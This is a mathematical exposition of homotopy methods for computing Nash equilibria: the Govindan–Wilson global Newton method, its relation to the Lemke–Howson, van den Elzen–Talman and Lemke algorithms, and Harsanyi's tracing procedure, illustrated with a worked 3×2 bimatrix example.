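Both basic variables now have coefficient 12, and the solution is x₂ = 3/12 and x₃ = 2/12, which matches the earlier calculation.

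Dividing by the previous pivot element never leaves a remainder. By Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of linear equations as a ratio of determinants, every number in the table is, up to sign, a determinant of some of the original integers, and therefore an integer. The division keeps the length of these numbers within the bound for determinants, which is polynomial in the size of the game regardless of the number of pivots. Without it, the numbers would still be correct but could double in length with each pivot. Kontogiannis and colleagues use the same bound to show that the equilibrium probabilities of a nondegenerate game with rational payoffs can be written down exactly in polynomial space. *The Lemke Howson Algorithm*, part of the documentation of Nashpy, a Python library for two-player games, describes an implementation that uses integer pivoting on one table for P and another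 for Q.

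## The Govindan–Wilson global Newton method

Govindan and Wilson's global Newton method starts with a game that is easy to solve because large bonuses determine what everyone plays, then follows the equilibrium as the bonuses shrink to zero. It does not need the two polytopes, and it also works for games with three or more players.

Let g be a vector with one entry for each pure strategy of every player. In the game with bonus λg, a player who uses strategy k receives λgₖ on top of the usual payoff, whatever the others do. At λ = 0 this is the original game. In the 3 × 2 example, g = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) puts the whole bonus on row 2. The row player's payoffs from the three rows are then 3, 2 + 3y₅ + λ and 6y₅, and the column player's payoffs do not change.

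If λ is greater than 1, row 2 is the best response to every y, and the only equilibrium is row 2 and column 5. If λ is less than −1/2, the only equilibrium is row 1 and column 4. For every λ in between, there are three equilibria.

Lowering λ from 2 in small steps and solving the game again each time works until λ = 1, where the equilibrium of row 2 and column 5 disappears. Just below λ = 1, the row player uses row 3 with probability 2/5 in the closest remaining equilibrium, so the solution seems to jump, but the jump disappears in better coordinates.

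### The structure theorem

Let σ = (x, y) be a pair of mixed strategies, written as one vector, and let v(σ) be the vector of payoffs that each pure strategy would earn against it. In the example v(σ) has five entries, the three entries of Ay followed by the two of Bᵀx. Put

z = σ + v(σ).

If σ is an equilibrium, the probabilities and payoffs can be recovered from their sum z using the projection r, which replaces each player's part of z by the closest probability vector. This projection subtracts the same number t from all of the player's entries and replaces negative results by zero, with t chosen so that the results sum to 1.

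Suppose σ is an equilibrium and a player's best payoff is u. Each strategy the player uses earns u, so its entry in z is its probability plus u. An unused strategy has probability zero and earns at most u, so its entry is at most u. Subtracting u from every entry therefore leaves the used strategies with their probabilities and the others with entries that are zero or negative. Hence r(z) = σ, and t is the player's equilibrium payoff u.

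Conversely, if r(σ + v(σ)) = σ, then every strategy in the player's support has a payoff of exactly t and every other strategy has a payoff of at most t, which is the best-response condition. So σ is an equilibrium exactly when r(σ + v(σ)) = σ. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, credit this characterization to Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993).

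At the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, for example, the rows earn 3, 4 and 4 and both columns earn 12/5. The row player's part of z is (3, 4.6, 4.4). Subtracting t = 4 gives (−1, 0.6, 0.4), and the projection is (0, 3/5, 2/5). The −1 means that row 1 earns 1 less than the best payoff. After t is subtracted, a positive entry of z is a probability and a negative entry is a payoff shortfall, so the sign of each entry expresses the either/or condition of the linear complementarity problem.

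Bonuses fit in easily, since they simply add to v. An equilibrium σ of the game with bonus λg corresponds to z = σ + v(σ) + λg, and σ = r(z) as before. Solving for the bonus gives

F(z) = z − r(z) − v(r(z)) = λg.

The method solves this system, which has as many equations as unknowns and no inequalities. Every z solves it for some bonus. For example, the arbitrary choice z = (3, 6, 6, 2, 5) projects to x = (0, 1/2, 1/2) and y = (0, 1), against which the rows earn 3, 5 and 6 and the columns earn 5/2 and 2. Then F(z) = (0, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 2). With these bonuses, rows 2 and 3 both earn 11/2 and row 1 earns 3, while column 5 earns 4 and column 4 earns 2, so (x, y) is an equilibrium of the game with these bonuses.

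So each list of five numbers corresponds to exactly one choice of five bonuses together with an equilibrium of the resulting game, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. Kohlberg and Mertens's structure theorem establishes this for all games. To get from bonuses to arbitrary payoffs, we treat the row player's average payoff in each row as a bonus for that row, and the column player's average payoff in each column as a bonus for that column. The twelve payoffs of a 3 × 2 game can then be described by these five averages and seven numbers for how the payoffs vary around them. If we keep the seven and replace the five averages and the equilibrium with the five entries of z, we get twelve unrestricted numbers, as many as it takes to describe the game alone.

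The set of all pairs of a game and an equilibrium is therefore homeomorphic to the space of games, but it is folded over that space. When the bonus on row 2 of the example is between −1/2 and 1, the set has three layers over the game, one for each equilibrium. The coordinates z give a position on the folded set, and the game and equilibrium change continuously with z. Ickstadt and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for semidefinite games, in which strategies are matrices instead of probability vectors.

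### The direction of travel

The method follows the curve of points (z, λ) that satisfy F(z) = λg. Let both depend on a parameter s that measures progress, and differentiate:

DF · z′ = λ′g,

where DF is the matrix of partial derivatives of F and the prime denotes the rate of change with s. If DF is invertible, one can choose λ′ and solve for z′. To avoid the inverse, use the adjugate matrix adj(DF), whose entries are determinants of the matrices that remain after deleting one row and one column of DF, with alternating signs and transposed. It satisfies DF · adj(DF) = det(DF) · I for every square matrix, invertible or not. Therefore

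z′ = −adj(DF) · g and λ′ = −det DF

solves the equation. Reversing both signs gives the same curve in the other direction. The minus signs make λ fall at the start, where the strategies are pure, r is locally constant, DF is the identity matrix and its determinant is 1. From then on the formula settles the direction by itself: λ falls where the determinant is positive and rises where it is negative. With a single unknown it is the rule from the example of the curve that bends back, where λ′(s) was −∂H/∂x.

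Blum and colleagues write the derivative as DF = I − (I + Dv) · Dr. With two players, Dv is the matrix C of the linear complementarity problem, so it consists of the payoffs. Dr depends only on which strategies have positive probability. For a player who uses k strategies, the rows and columns of Dr for those strategies have 1 − 1/k on the diagonal and −1/k off it, and the player's other entries are zero.

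The point λ = 1 in the example shows what this buys. When the row player has just begun to mix rows 2 and 3 and the column player still plays column 5, DF is

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | z₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| F₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| F₄ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| F₅ | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary Newton step that lowers λ by, say, 0.01 would need a change in z that lowers F₂ by 0.01 and leaves the other entries unchanged. But the second and third rows of DF are the same, so F₂ and F₃ must change by the same amount, and no such step exists for any decrease in λ, however small.

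The adjugate formula still gives a direction here. Since the determinant is zero, λ′ = 0 and λ stays at 1, while z′ = (0, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −2). The row player shifts probability from row 2 to row 3, which raises column 4's payoff at rate 1/2 and lowers column 5's at rate 2. At the start, z = (3, 7, 6, 2, 5), so column 5's payoff exceeds column 4's by 4 − 2 = 2. This gap shrinks at rate 5/2 and reaches zero at s = 4/5, when x₃ has grown to 2/5. The jump in the strategies is therefore a segment of the curve on which λ is constant.

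The formula fails only where det DF and adj(DF) · g are both zero. This happens if the rank of DF is at least two below full, or if it is one below full and g is a combination of the columns of DF. With the DF in the table, g = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) would give no direction. The choice of g has to exclude both cases.

### Smale's version of Newton's method

Newton's method solves f(x) = 0 by repeatedly replacing x with x − Df(x)⁻¹f(x). If the steps become infinitely small, the method becomes the differential equation x′ = −Df(x)⁻¹f(x). Along a solution, the vector f(x) keeps its direction and shrinks to zero. The equation breaks down where Df(x) is singular, because the velocity becomes infinite.

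Smale (1976), in *A convergent process of price adjustment and global Newton methods*, changed the sign of the velocity according to the sign of det Df(x). The vector f(x) still stays on one line, but it grows while the determinant is negative. After a change of speed, the equation is x′ = −adj(Df(x)) · f(x), whose right-hand side stays finite even where Df(x) is singular. Smale originally applied the method to markets, where x is a list of prices and f(x) is the excess of demand over supply.

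On a Govindan–Wilson path, F(z) = λg is always a multiple of g, so Smale's equation produces the same curve. But Smale's velocity contains the factor F(z), which is zero at a solution, so the process stops there. Replacing F(z) with g removes the factor λ, so the path continues through λ = 0 and may reach further equilibria.

Smale's method needs a region on whose boundary the velocity points inward, so that the path cannot escape. In the game, the large bonus ensures this condition.

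### The start and the guarantee

A strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do if its bonus exceeds each alternative's bonus by more than the alternative's payoff can ever exceed its own. If each player has a single strategy with the largest entry in g, this happens for all players once λ is large enough. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone plays the strategy with the largest bonus, and z can be computed directly as σ + v(σ) + λg.

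In a nondegenerate two-player game, a large enough bonus on a single strategy guarantees a unique equilibrium, because it makes that strategy dominant and the other player has only one best response to it. Herings and Peeters point out that any bonus above the largest difference between two payoffs of the same player is large enough. In the example, that is any bonus above 6, although a bonus of 1 already works.

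The general homotopy argument applies here, so the curve through the start leads to an equilibrium of the original game. For almost every g, the solutions of F(z) = λg form curves without branches or end points. The curves stay bounded as long as λ does, since every solution has the form σ + v(σ) + λg. The start is the only solution at large λ, so the curve cannot return to it.

The curve has no end, so it must continue toward λ = −∞, crossing λ = 0 on the way. A generic curve crosses zero an odd number of times, first downward and then alternating in direction, and each crossing is an equilibrium of the original game. A program can stop at the first equilibrium or continue along the curve to look for others.

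"Almost every g" means that the exceptions have measure zero in the space of bonus vectors, so a randomly drawn g works with probability one. One exception is a g that gives rows 1 and 2 of the example the same bonus and the other strategies none. However large the bonus is, it removes only row 3, and the remaining 2 × 2 game has three equilibria: row 1 with column 4, row 2 with column 5, and a mixed one. The starting point is therefore not unique, and a path that leaves one of the three can come back to another.

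The result concerns the curve, not the program that follows it, and it does not bound the curve's length. It also leaves open what happens at λ = 0 if the original game has infinitely many equilibria, because the solutions of F(z) = 0 are then not all isolated. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, ran the method on a three-player game with a continuum of equilibria. The program followed the path down to λ = 0.000025, then stopped because of numerical error. It reported no equilibrium, although the point it had reached was an equilibrium to four decimal places.

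In game trees, a player can do anything at a position that play never reaches, so equilibria routinely come in continua and the path can branch. Govindan and Wilson's version for game trees, described by Blum and colleagues, addresses this by requiring every probability to be at least some small ε. As ε goes to zero, the equilibria it finds converge to a perfect equilibrium, meaning one that survives small mistakes by the players. *Global Newton Method for Stochastic Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2008) extends the method to games that move between states over time.

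### Three equilibria on one path

The whole path of the example, with the bonus on row 2, consists of seven segments.

| Segment | Strategies in use | λ | What moves | det DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 2; column 5 | falls to 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 2 | rows 2, 3; column 5 | stays at 1 | x from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 0 |
| 3 | rows 2, 3; columns 4, 5 | falls from 1 to −1/2 | y from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) | 15/4 |
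| 4 | rows 1, 2, 3; columns 4, 5 | stays at −1/2 | x from (0, 3/5, 2/5) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | rows 1, 2; columns 4, 5 | rises from −1/2 to 1 | y from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) | −9/4 |
| 6 | rows 1, 2; column 4 | stays at 1 | x from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 7 | row 1; column 4 | falls from 1 without limit | nothing | 1 |

On segment 1, row 2 has payoff 5 + λ against column 5 and row 3 has payoff 6, so the equilibrium lasts until λ = 1. There, both rows have payoff 6, and the row player may mix them in any proportion as long as column 5 remains a best response. Column 4's payoff equals column 5's at x = (0, 3/5, 2/5).

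Now the column player is indifferent and can mix too. Rows 2 and 3 must continue to tie, so 2 + 3y₅ + λ = 6y₅, or

λ = 3y₅ − 2.

As y₅ falls from 1, λ also falls, reaching 0 at y₅ = 2/3. This is the first equilibrium of the original game on the path, ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)). Lemke–Howson with label 2 missing finds the same equilibrium through the same corners. If one equilibrium is enough, the program can stop here.

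Beyond it, λ is negative and a fine reduces row 2's payoff. Row 1's payoff is 3, and rows 2 and 3 each have payoff 6y₅ after the fine, so all three are equal at y₅ = 1/2, where the fine is 1/2. On segment 4, the row player adds row 1 to the mixture. The column player must stay indifferent, which requires x₁ + 3x₃ = 2x₂. Since x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, the path follows the line segment from (0, 3/5, 2/5) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), where row 3 drops out.

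Rows 1 and 2 now have to tie, so 3 = 2 + 3y₅ + λ and

λ = 1 − 3y₅.

The sign of the y₅ term has changed, so λ now rises as y₅ continues to fall. It passes 0 at y₅ = 1/3, which gives the second equilibrium, ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)), and reaches 1 at y₅ = 0. The payoff to row 3 is 6y₅, which is below 3 all along this segment, so row 3 stays out of the support.

At λ = 1 the column player plays only column 4, and rows 1 and 2 both give the row player a payoff of 3. Column 4 remains the best response as long as x₁ ≥ 2x₂, so the row player can move from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to row 1 alone. The bonus then adds nothing to the row player's payoff because row 2 is not played. It can fall from 1 to 0, where the path reaches the pure equilibrium ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)), and then to any negative number.

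The signs of the determinant agree with these movements. The determinant is positive on segments 1, 3 and 7, where λ falls, and negative on segment 5, where λ rises. It is zero on the other three segments, each of which has one more row in use than columns. On these segments the column player's mixture must satisfy one more tie than it has free probabilities, which is possible only at a particular λ. λ therefore stays fixed while the row player's mixture, which has a degree of freedom left over, moves. With a bonus on row 2, each of the example's two turning points (where λ changes direction) is a whole segment of this kind instead of a single point.

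The path from λ = 2 to λ = −1 therefore passes through the levels between −1/2 and 1 three times. In z, the seven pieces are straight line segments joined end to end. At λ = 0 on segment 7, for instance, z = (4, 2, 0, 4, 2). Subtracting 3 from each player's entries gives (1, −1, −3) and (1, −1), where the positive entries mark the two pure strategies in use and the negative entries give the shortfalls of the other three.

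### Straight segments and curves

With two players, v is linear in σ, and r is linear in z as long as the supports do not change. DF and the direction of travel are therefore constant between changes of support. A program needs to do work only at these changes, where it computes the new direction, calculates how far it can go before some probability or shortfall reaches zero, and moves there in a single step. This is the minimum ratio test again, and the arithmetic can be exact.

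With three players, the payoff of a pure strategy depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, and with n players on products of n − 1 probabilities. The solutions between two changes of support then lie on a curve. Turocy's main example has three players with two strategies each. Let y and w be the probabilities with which the second and third players use their first strategies. The first player's first strategy pays more than the second by

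(2y − 1)(12w − 3).

Wherever the first player mixes along the path, this product plus the difference between the two bonuses must be zero. This equation describes a curved surface. Where all the players mix, the path lies in the intersection of three such surfaces.

The game has nine equilibria, the largest number of isolated equilibria possible for a game of its size. Turocy used a program by Blum and Shelton with a randomly chosen bonus vector and printed the points where the path changes support. With payoffs scaled so that the largest is 1, λ falls to −0.49, rises to −0.24, and later reaches −1.13, 0.12, 0.49 and −1.69 before rising again and making a last descent. The path crosses λ = 0 seven times and so yields seven of the nine equilibria.

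Two of the seven equilibria lie within one piece of the path, between the printed λ values −0.24 and −1.13. All three players mix there, and λ rises above zero and drops below it again without any change of support. This cannot happen with two players, because λ changes at a constant rate on a straight segment. A program that checked only the sign of λ at the two ends would miss both equilibria, so the step size matters on a curved piece even when every computed point is accurate.

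A program therefore has to move along the tangent in small steps, and each step takes it slightly off the curve. Herings and Peeters compare this type of method, called predictor-corrector, with a simplicial one, which cuts the space into small cells, replaces the equations with linear ones in each cell, and follows the resulting approximate curve exactly.

The procedure that Blum and colleagues describe, which is Govindan and Wilson's with a variable step size, works as follows between two changes of support:

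1. Compute DF at the current point, and from it the direction of travel.
2. Calculate the distance to the next change of support in this direction and go a fraction of the way. If λ changes sign during the step, record an equilibrium.
3. If F(z) has drifted too far from λg, hold λ fixed and use ordinary Newton steps to find a nearby z that reduces the difference.
4. If this does not help enough, take smaller steps. As a last resort, change g.

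The program must also stop exactly at each change of support, because r has a kink there and the old derivative is wrong on the other side. Herings and Peeters remove such kinks in a related homotopy. They give each pure strategy a variable α and set its probability to the square of α's positive part and its shortfall to the square of α's negative part. These squares have slope zero at α = 0, so the path becomes smooth, and standard software can follow it without tracking supports.

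Govindan and Wilson call the last resort a "wobble". It relies on the property that every z belongs to some game. If z has drifted off the curve, it is still an exact equilibrium point for the bonus F(z), so the program removes the error by replacing g with F(z)/λ. However, it then follows a different curve, for which the argument about the unique start no longer holds. If λ is close to zero, the division also turns a small error into a large change in g. Blum and colleagues report that the corrections occasionally make the algorithm cycle, and that random restarts and smaller steps can help. The wobble changes only the bonus, and the equilibria at λ = 0 do not depend on the bonus, so if the altered path reaches λ = 0, it still ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

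Each step takes time at least cubic in the total number of pure strategies, because of the matrix calculations. With many players, computing the derivatives of the payoffs takes even longer. Each entry of Dv is the payoff to one player when that player and one other use given pure strategies, averaged over everything the remaining players might do. With two strategies each, this is a sum of 2⁸ = 256 terms for ten players and 262,144 terms for twenty. Blum and colleagues speed up the calculation for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. One step then takes polynomial time in the number of players, if the number of others affecting each player's payoff stays bounded. Nobody has a comparable result on the number of steps.

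### A faster start with more players

A path that starts from large bonuses may pass through many equilibria of the intermediate games before it nears λ = 0. In *Computing Nash equilibria by iterated polymatrix approximation*, Govindan and Wilson (2004) proposed starting closer to λ = 0 by repeatedly approximating the game with a polymatrix game. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player and adds up the payoffs. These payoffs are linear, so a variant of Lemke–Howson can solve the game by pivoting.

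Given a mixed strategy for each player in an n-player game, one can build a polymatrix game from the entries of Dv. Its payoff for strategy a against another player's strategy b is a's expected payoff when that player uses b and everyone else mixes as given. In Turocy's example, the first player's first strategy yields 9 if both others use their first strategies, 3 if both use their second, and 0 otherwise, so it yields 3 on average if both mix equally. In the polymatrix game, it yields 9/2 against either opponent's first strategy and 3/2 against either opponent's second. Against equal mixtures, it yields 3 from each opponent, or 6 in total.

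The total is twice the original payoff, and with n players it is n − 1 times the original payoff for every strategy. Since this factor doesn't change any player's best responses, the given mixed strategies are an equilibrium of the original game exactly when they are an equilibrium of their own polymatrix game. The search for such strategies starts from random strategies σ. Each round builds the polymatrix game at σ, solves it, and moves σ toward the solution, using the last two rounds to estimate how the solution responds to σ. The search stops when σ and the solution nearly coincide. With two players no iteration is needed, because the polymatrix game is the original game.

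The iteration need not converge, and when it does, the result is only approximate. But an approximate equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of a game with slightly different bonuses, which can be computed from the projection, so the global Newton method can start there. The starting point may no longer be the only equilibrium of its game, so the path could return to another equilibrium of that game without ever reaching λ = 0. Blum and colleagues report that in practice the method always reached an equilibrium when they made the approximation accurate enough, and that starting from the approximation reduced total running time substantially.

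The head start can also change which equilibrium the algorithm finds. On the three-player example, the polymatrix program returned the equilibrium in which all three players use their first strategies, one of the two that the global Newton run had missed.

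## Lemke–Howson as a special case of the Govindan–Wilson homotopy

In any nondegenerate bimatrix game, the Govindan–Wilson path with a bonus on one pure strategy reaches its first equilibrium through the same corners as the Lemke–Howson path with that strategy's label missing. Herings and Peeters credit this observation to a 1992 paper by Wilson. The proof uses little more than the best-response condition.

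### Why the two paths coincide

Let k be a row; the case of a column follows by exchanging the players. We claim that a pair of mixed strategies (x, y) has every label except possibly k exactly when it is an equilibrium of the game with bonus λ on row k for some λ ≥ 0.

Suppose that (x, y) has every label except possibly k. The bonus does not affect the column player's payoffs, so y is still a best response to x. If xₖ = 0, the pair also has label k, so it is an equilibrium of the original game and λ = 0 works. If xₖ > 0, let u be the row player's best payoff against y without the bonus, and set λ = u − (Ay)ₖ, the shortfall of row k. Row k then earns u. Every other row in use also earns u, because its label is present, and no row earns more, so x is a best response to y.

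Suppose that (x, y) is an equilibrium of the game with bonus λ ≥ 0 on row k. The bonus does not change the column player's payoffs, so the labels of all columns are present. Any other row in use is a best response in the game with the bonus. It is also a best response in the original game, because removing the bonus can lower only row k's payoff. Its label is therefore present, and only label k can be missing.

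This half of the proof fails if λ is negative. At λ = −1/2 in the example, the Govindan–Wilson path passes through mixtures of all three rows against y = (1/2, 1/2). Without the fine on row 2, the rows' payoffs are 3, 7/2 and 3, so these pairs have label 2 but lack labels 1 and 3, and Lemke–Howson never visits such points.

If the row player mixes row k with other rows, only one value of the bonus λ is possible, because row k must tie with them. If the row player uses row k alone, any larger λ also works, and if row k is unplayed, any smaller λ does. So λ can change while both strategies stay fixed only at the start, where the row player uses row k alone and the column player uses the unique best response to it, or at an equilibrium of the original game in which row k is unplayed.

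*Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) describes the Lemke–Howson path as ending when the nonoptimal strategy either becomes optimal or has probability zero. With label 2 missing, λ reaches 0 when row 2 becomes optimal. With label 3 missing, the path starts at row 3 and column 4, and row 3 needs a bonus of 3 to tie with row 1. The row player moves from row 3 to row 1, and label 3 returns when x₃ reaches 0. The bonus is still 3 and can then fall to 0 without any effect.

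One can also read λ off the polytope Q. Points on the path are scaled so that the row player's payoff, including the bonus, is 1. Hence (Ay)ₖ + λ(y₄ + y₅) = 1 in the example, which gives

λ = rₖ / (y₄ + y₅),

where rₖ is the slack variable of row k. At the artificial equilibrium y is zero and rₖ is 1, so the artificial equilibrium corresponds to an infinite bonus. The stages for label 2 then match one to one.

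| Lemke–Howson step | y in Q | λ | Govindan–Wilson path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x moves from the origin to row 2 | (0, 0) | infinite | finds the start, row 2 and column 5 |
| 2: y moves from the origin to column 5 | (0, 0) to (0, 1/6) | falls to 1 | segment 1 |
| 3: x moves to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (0, 1/6) | stays at 1 | segment 2 |
| 4: y moves to (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1/6) to (1/12, 1/6) | falls to 0 | segment 3, as far as λ = 0 |

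### The bonus can rise

In this game, λ never rises on any of the five paths from the artificial equilibrium. In other games, the bonus may have to go up as well as down so that the equilibrium changes continuously, as *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) points out.

A small change to the example produces a reversal. Let row 1 pay the row player 1 instead of 3 in both columns, and let label 1 be missing. With a large bonus on row 1, the players use row 1 and column 4. At λ = 1, rows 1 and 2 both earn 2, and the row player shifts to (2/3, 1/3, 0), where column 5 does as well as column 4. From there the column player mixes, and rows 1 and 2 must continue to tie:

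1 + λ = 2 + 3y₅, so λ = 1 + 3y₅.

Since y₅ can only increase from 0, the bonus rises from 1 to 3. At y₅ = 2/3, row 3 also becomes a best response, and the row player shifts to (0, 3/5, 2/5), which no longer uses row 1. Label 1 is then present again, and the bonus can fall from 3 to 0 without changing either player's strategy. Lemke–Howson makes the same kind of pivot throughout, whether the bonus falls, rises or stays constant.

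Whether there is a reversal also depends on which parameter one tracks. Herings and Peeters give a second homotopy with the same path. It leaves the payoffs unchanged and instead requires the row player to use row k with at least a minimum probability, which starts at 1 and ends at 0. In the modified game, this minimum falls from 1 to 2/3, stays there while the bonus rises, and then falls to 0. The minimum changes when the row player's mixture changes, and the bonus changes when the column player's does.

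### Starting from any strategy pair

Minimum probabilities also lead to a more flexible algorithm, which Antoon van den Elzen and Dolf Talman published in 1991. The user chooses any pair of mixed strategies (p, q) as the starting point. A variable z₀ begins at 1, and each player must use every pure strategy with at least z₀ times its probability in the starting pair. The remaining weight, 1 − z₀, is free. The strategies on the path are therefore

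x = z₀p + (1 − z₀)x\* and y = z₀q + (1 − z₀)y\*,

where each starred strategy is a best response to the other player's full strategy, y or x. At z₀ = 0 the restrictions are gone and (x, y) is an equilibrium. Lemke–Howson, in its minimum-probability version, restricts only one player.

In the original example, suppose the starting point is the pair of uniform strategies p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and q = (1/2, 1/2). The best response to q is row 2, and the best response to p is column 4.

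| z₀ | x\* | y\* | x and y at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls from 1 to 3/4 | row 2 | column 4 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (5/8, 3/8) |
| stays at 3/4 | row 2 | moves from column 4 to column 5 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (3/8, 5/8) |
| falls from 3/4 to 2/3 | row 2 | column 5 | (2/9, 5/9, 2/9), (1/3, 2/3) |
| stays at 2/3 | moves from row 2 to (0, 13/15, 2/15) | column 5 | (2/9, 23/45, 4/15), (1/3, 2/3) |
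| falls from 2/3 to 0 | moves to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | moves from column 5 to (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3) |

Both players' strategies change together in the first and third stages, which never happens on a Lemke–Howson path. Like the bonus, z₀ need not fall steadily. In a game tree from von Stengel and colleagues, it falls from 1 to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to 0.

Herings and Peeters see two advantages in being able to choose the starting point. A user can start at a reasonable guess about the equilibrium, or try several starting points to look for several equilibria. A third advantage arises in degenerate games, where the algorithm finds a perfect equilibrium if the starting pair gives every pure strategy positive probability. The equilibrium is perfect because the final strategies are best responses to every pair on the last stage before the end, and these pairs also give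 every pure strategy positive probability. The small forced probabilities act as the players' mistakes.

The 2 × 2 game in which both players receive 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere shows the difference. Its bottom right cell is an equilibrium but not a perfect one. From any starting pair with positive probabilities, the top row and the left column are the only best responses, so the van den Elzen–Talman path goes straight to the top left cell. Lemke–Howson with the bottom row's label missing can end at the bottom right, depending on how the lexicographic rule breaks ties.

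### Lemke's algorithm

Von Stengel and colleagues showed that the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm is a case of an older method, which Lemke published in 1965 for general linear complementarity problems. Such a problem asks for z ≥ 0 and w = b + Mz ≥ 0 with zᵀw = 0, for a given square matrix M and vector b. If b has negative entries, z = 0 is not a solution. Lemke's algorithm adds one variable z₀ and a covering vector d:

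w = b + Mz + dz₀.

With a suitable d and a large enough z₀, the point z = 0 satisfies all the conditions. After each pivot, the partner of the variable that just left the basis enters, as in Lemke–Howson. The algorithm stops when z₀ leaves the basis and becomes zero.

Lemke–Howson keeps the linear equations and allows one product zₖwₖ to be positive, while Lemke's algorithm keeps every product at zero and shifts the equations. Savani, who gives a unified account of the two, notes that Lemke–Howson solves only bimatrix games, while Lemke's algorithm also solves more general problems. On those problems, however, Lemke's algorithm can fail because its path can follow an infinitely long edge.

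To obtain the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm, one writes the equilibrium conditions in terms of probabilities and best payoffs and puts −Aq and −Bᵀp in the covering vector. The row player's slack variables then become

r = u·1 − Ay′ − z₀Aq,

where u is the row player's best payoff, 1 is a column of ones, and y′ = (1 − z₀)y\* is the column player's free weight. Since Ay′ + z₀Aq is the payoff against the full strategy y, each entry of r is a shortfall, as in Lemke–Howson. The path cannot run off to infinity because the strategies stay within their bounded sets. Lemke–Howson fits the same pattern: if z₀ appears only in the slack variable of row k, as −z₀, it is the bonus on row k.

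### The tracing procedure as a bonus

John Harsanyi devised the linear tracing procedure in 1975 as a rule for determining which equilibrium rational players would choose in a game with several. He and Reinhard Selten made it part of their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

The procedure starts from a common prior, a shared belief (p, q) about what each player will do. At stage t, each player's payoff is t times the payoff against the opponent's current strategy plus 1 − t times the payoff against the prior. At t = 0, each player plays a best response to the prior. As t rises to 1, the opponent's current strategy replaces the prior, and the players reach an equilibrium of the original game. Goldberg and colleagues note the parallel with homotopy methods, which other researchers apparently discovered independently. In 1999 van den Elzen and Talman proved that for generic bimatrix games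 the procedure follows the same path as their algorithm.

Balthasar (2008), in *Equilibrium Tracing in Bimatrix Games*, proved that the Govindan–Wilson global Newton method includes the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm and, more generally, the linear tracing procedure. The payoffs show why. The row player's payoffs at stage t are tAy + (1 − t)Aq. Dividing them by t does not change any best response and gives

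Ay + λAq, with λ = (1 − t)/t.

The same applies to the column player with Bᵀp, so the tracing procedure is the homotopy with bonus vector g = (Aq, Bᵀp). As t rises from 0 to 1, λ falls from infinity to 0. In the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm, t is 1 − z₀, and x\* and y\* are the equilibrium strategies of the game with the bonus.

For the start in the middle of the example, g is (3, 7/2, 3) for the rows and (8/3, 2) for the columns. The first change of direction, at z₀ = 3/4, corresponds to λ = 3. Against row 2, column 4 then gives the column player a payoff of 2 + 3 · 8/3 = 10 and column 5 gives 4 + 3 · 2 = 10, so the column player can switch.

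A prior cannot produce every bonus vector, because the bonuses must be the payoffs against some mixed strategy. The prior p = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), q = (1/2, 1/2) gives bonuses of (3, 7/2, 3) for the rows and 5/2 for both columns. Adding the same amount to all of a player's strategies has no effect, so these bonuses are equivalent to a bonus of 1/2 on row 2 alone, which is the Lemke–Howson bonus for label 2. No prior reproduces the bonus for label 1, because rows 2 and 3 would have to tie with a lower payoff than row 1. They tie only at y₅ = 2/3, where their payoff is 4 and row 1's is 3.

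Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*, concludes that the Lemke–Howson and van den Elzen–Talman algorithms "differ substantially", although both are cases of the global Newton method. The restriction on the bonuses also affects which equilibria a path can reach.

With three or more players, dividing by t still turns the tracing procedure into a bonus homotopy, in which each strategy's bonus is its payoff against the prior. But forcing minimum probabilities is no longer equivalent to the tracing procedure. If two opponents each mix the prior with their current strategy, one may follow the prior while the other does not. Herings and Peeters note that in the tracing procedure, all opponents follow either the prior or their current strategies together, so their choices are correlated.

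### Lemke–Howson and global Newton compared

Lemke–Howson has m + n possible starts, one for each label. In the example, labels 1, 3 and 4 lead to the pure equilibrium, and labels 2 and 5 lead to the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. The global Newton method allows a continuum of bonus vectors g. Adding a constant to one player's bonuses has no effect, and multiplying g by a positive number only rescales λ, so the choice has m + n − 3 free dimensions, or two in the example. This freedom is useful for trying many different paths. Labels are simpler when only one equilibrium is needed, and each label gives a valid start in every nondegenerate game.

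Lemke–Howson stops at the first equilibrium it finds, but the global Newton method can continue. In the original game with a bonus on row 1, the players start at row 1 and column 4, and λ falls through 0 at the pure equilibrium. λ then reaches −1, rises through 0 at the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, reaches 1, and falls through 0 again at the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. Lemke–Howson with label 1 missing has two separate paths here, one joining the artificial equilibrium to the pure one and the other joining the two mixed equilibria. The global Newton method connects them by the stretch where λ goes from 0 to −1 and back.

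After finding an equilibrium, Lemke–Howson can also continue by dropping a different label. From the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, dropping label 1 leads to the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, and from there dropping label 2 leads to the pure equilibrium.

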